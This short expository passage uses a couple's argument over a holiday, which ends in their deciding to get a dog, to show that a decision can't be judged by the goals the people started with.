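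Suppose a couple argue about whether to holiday in the mountains or by the sea, and by midnight they agree to stay home and get a dog. Neither wanted a dog that morning, so an observer cannot judge the decision by the couple's original goals. They may have worked out what they really wanted, or they may have agreed because they were tired. To find out which, the observer would have to see whether the dog suits them, and that depends on what they want or need now.
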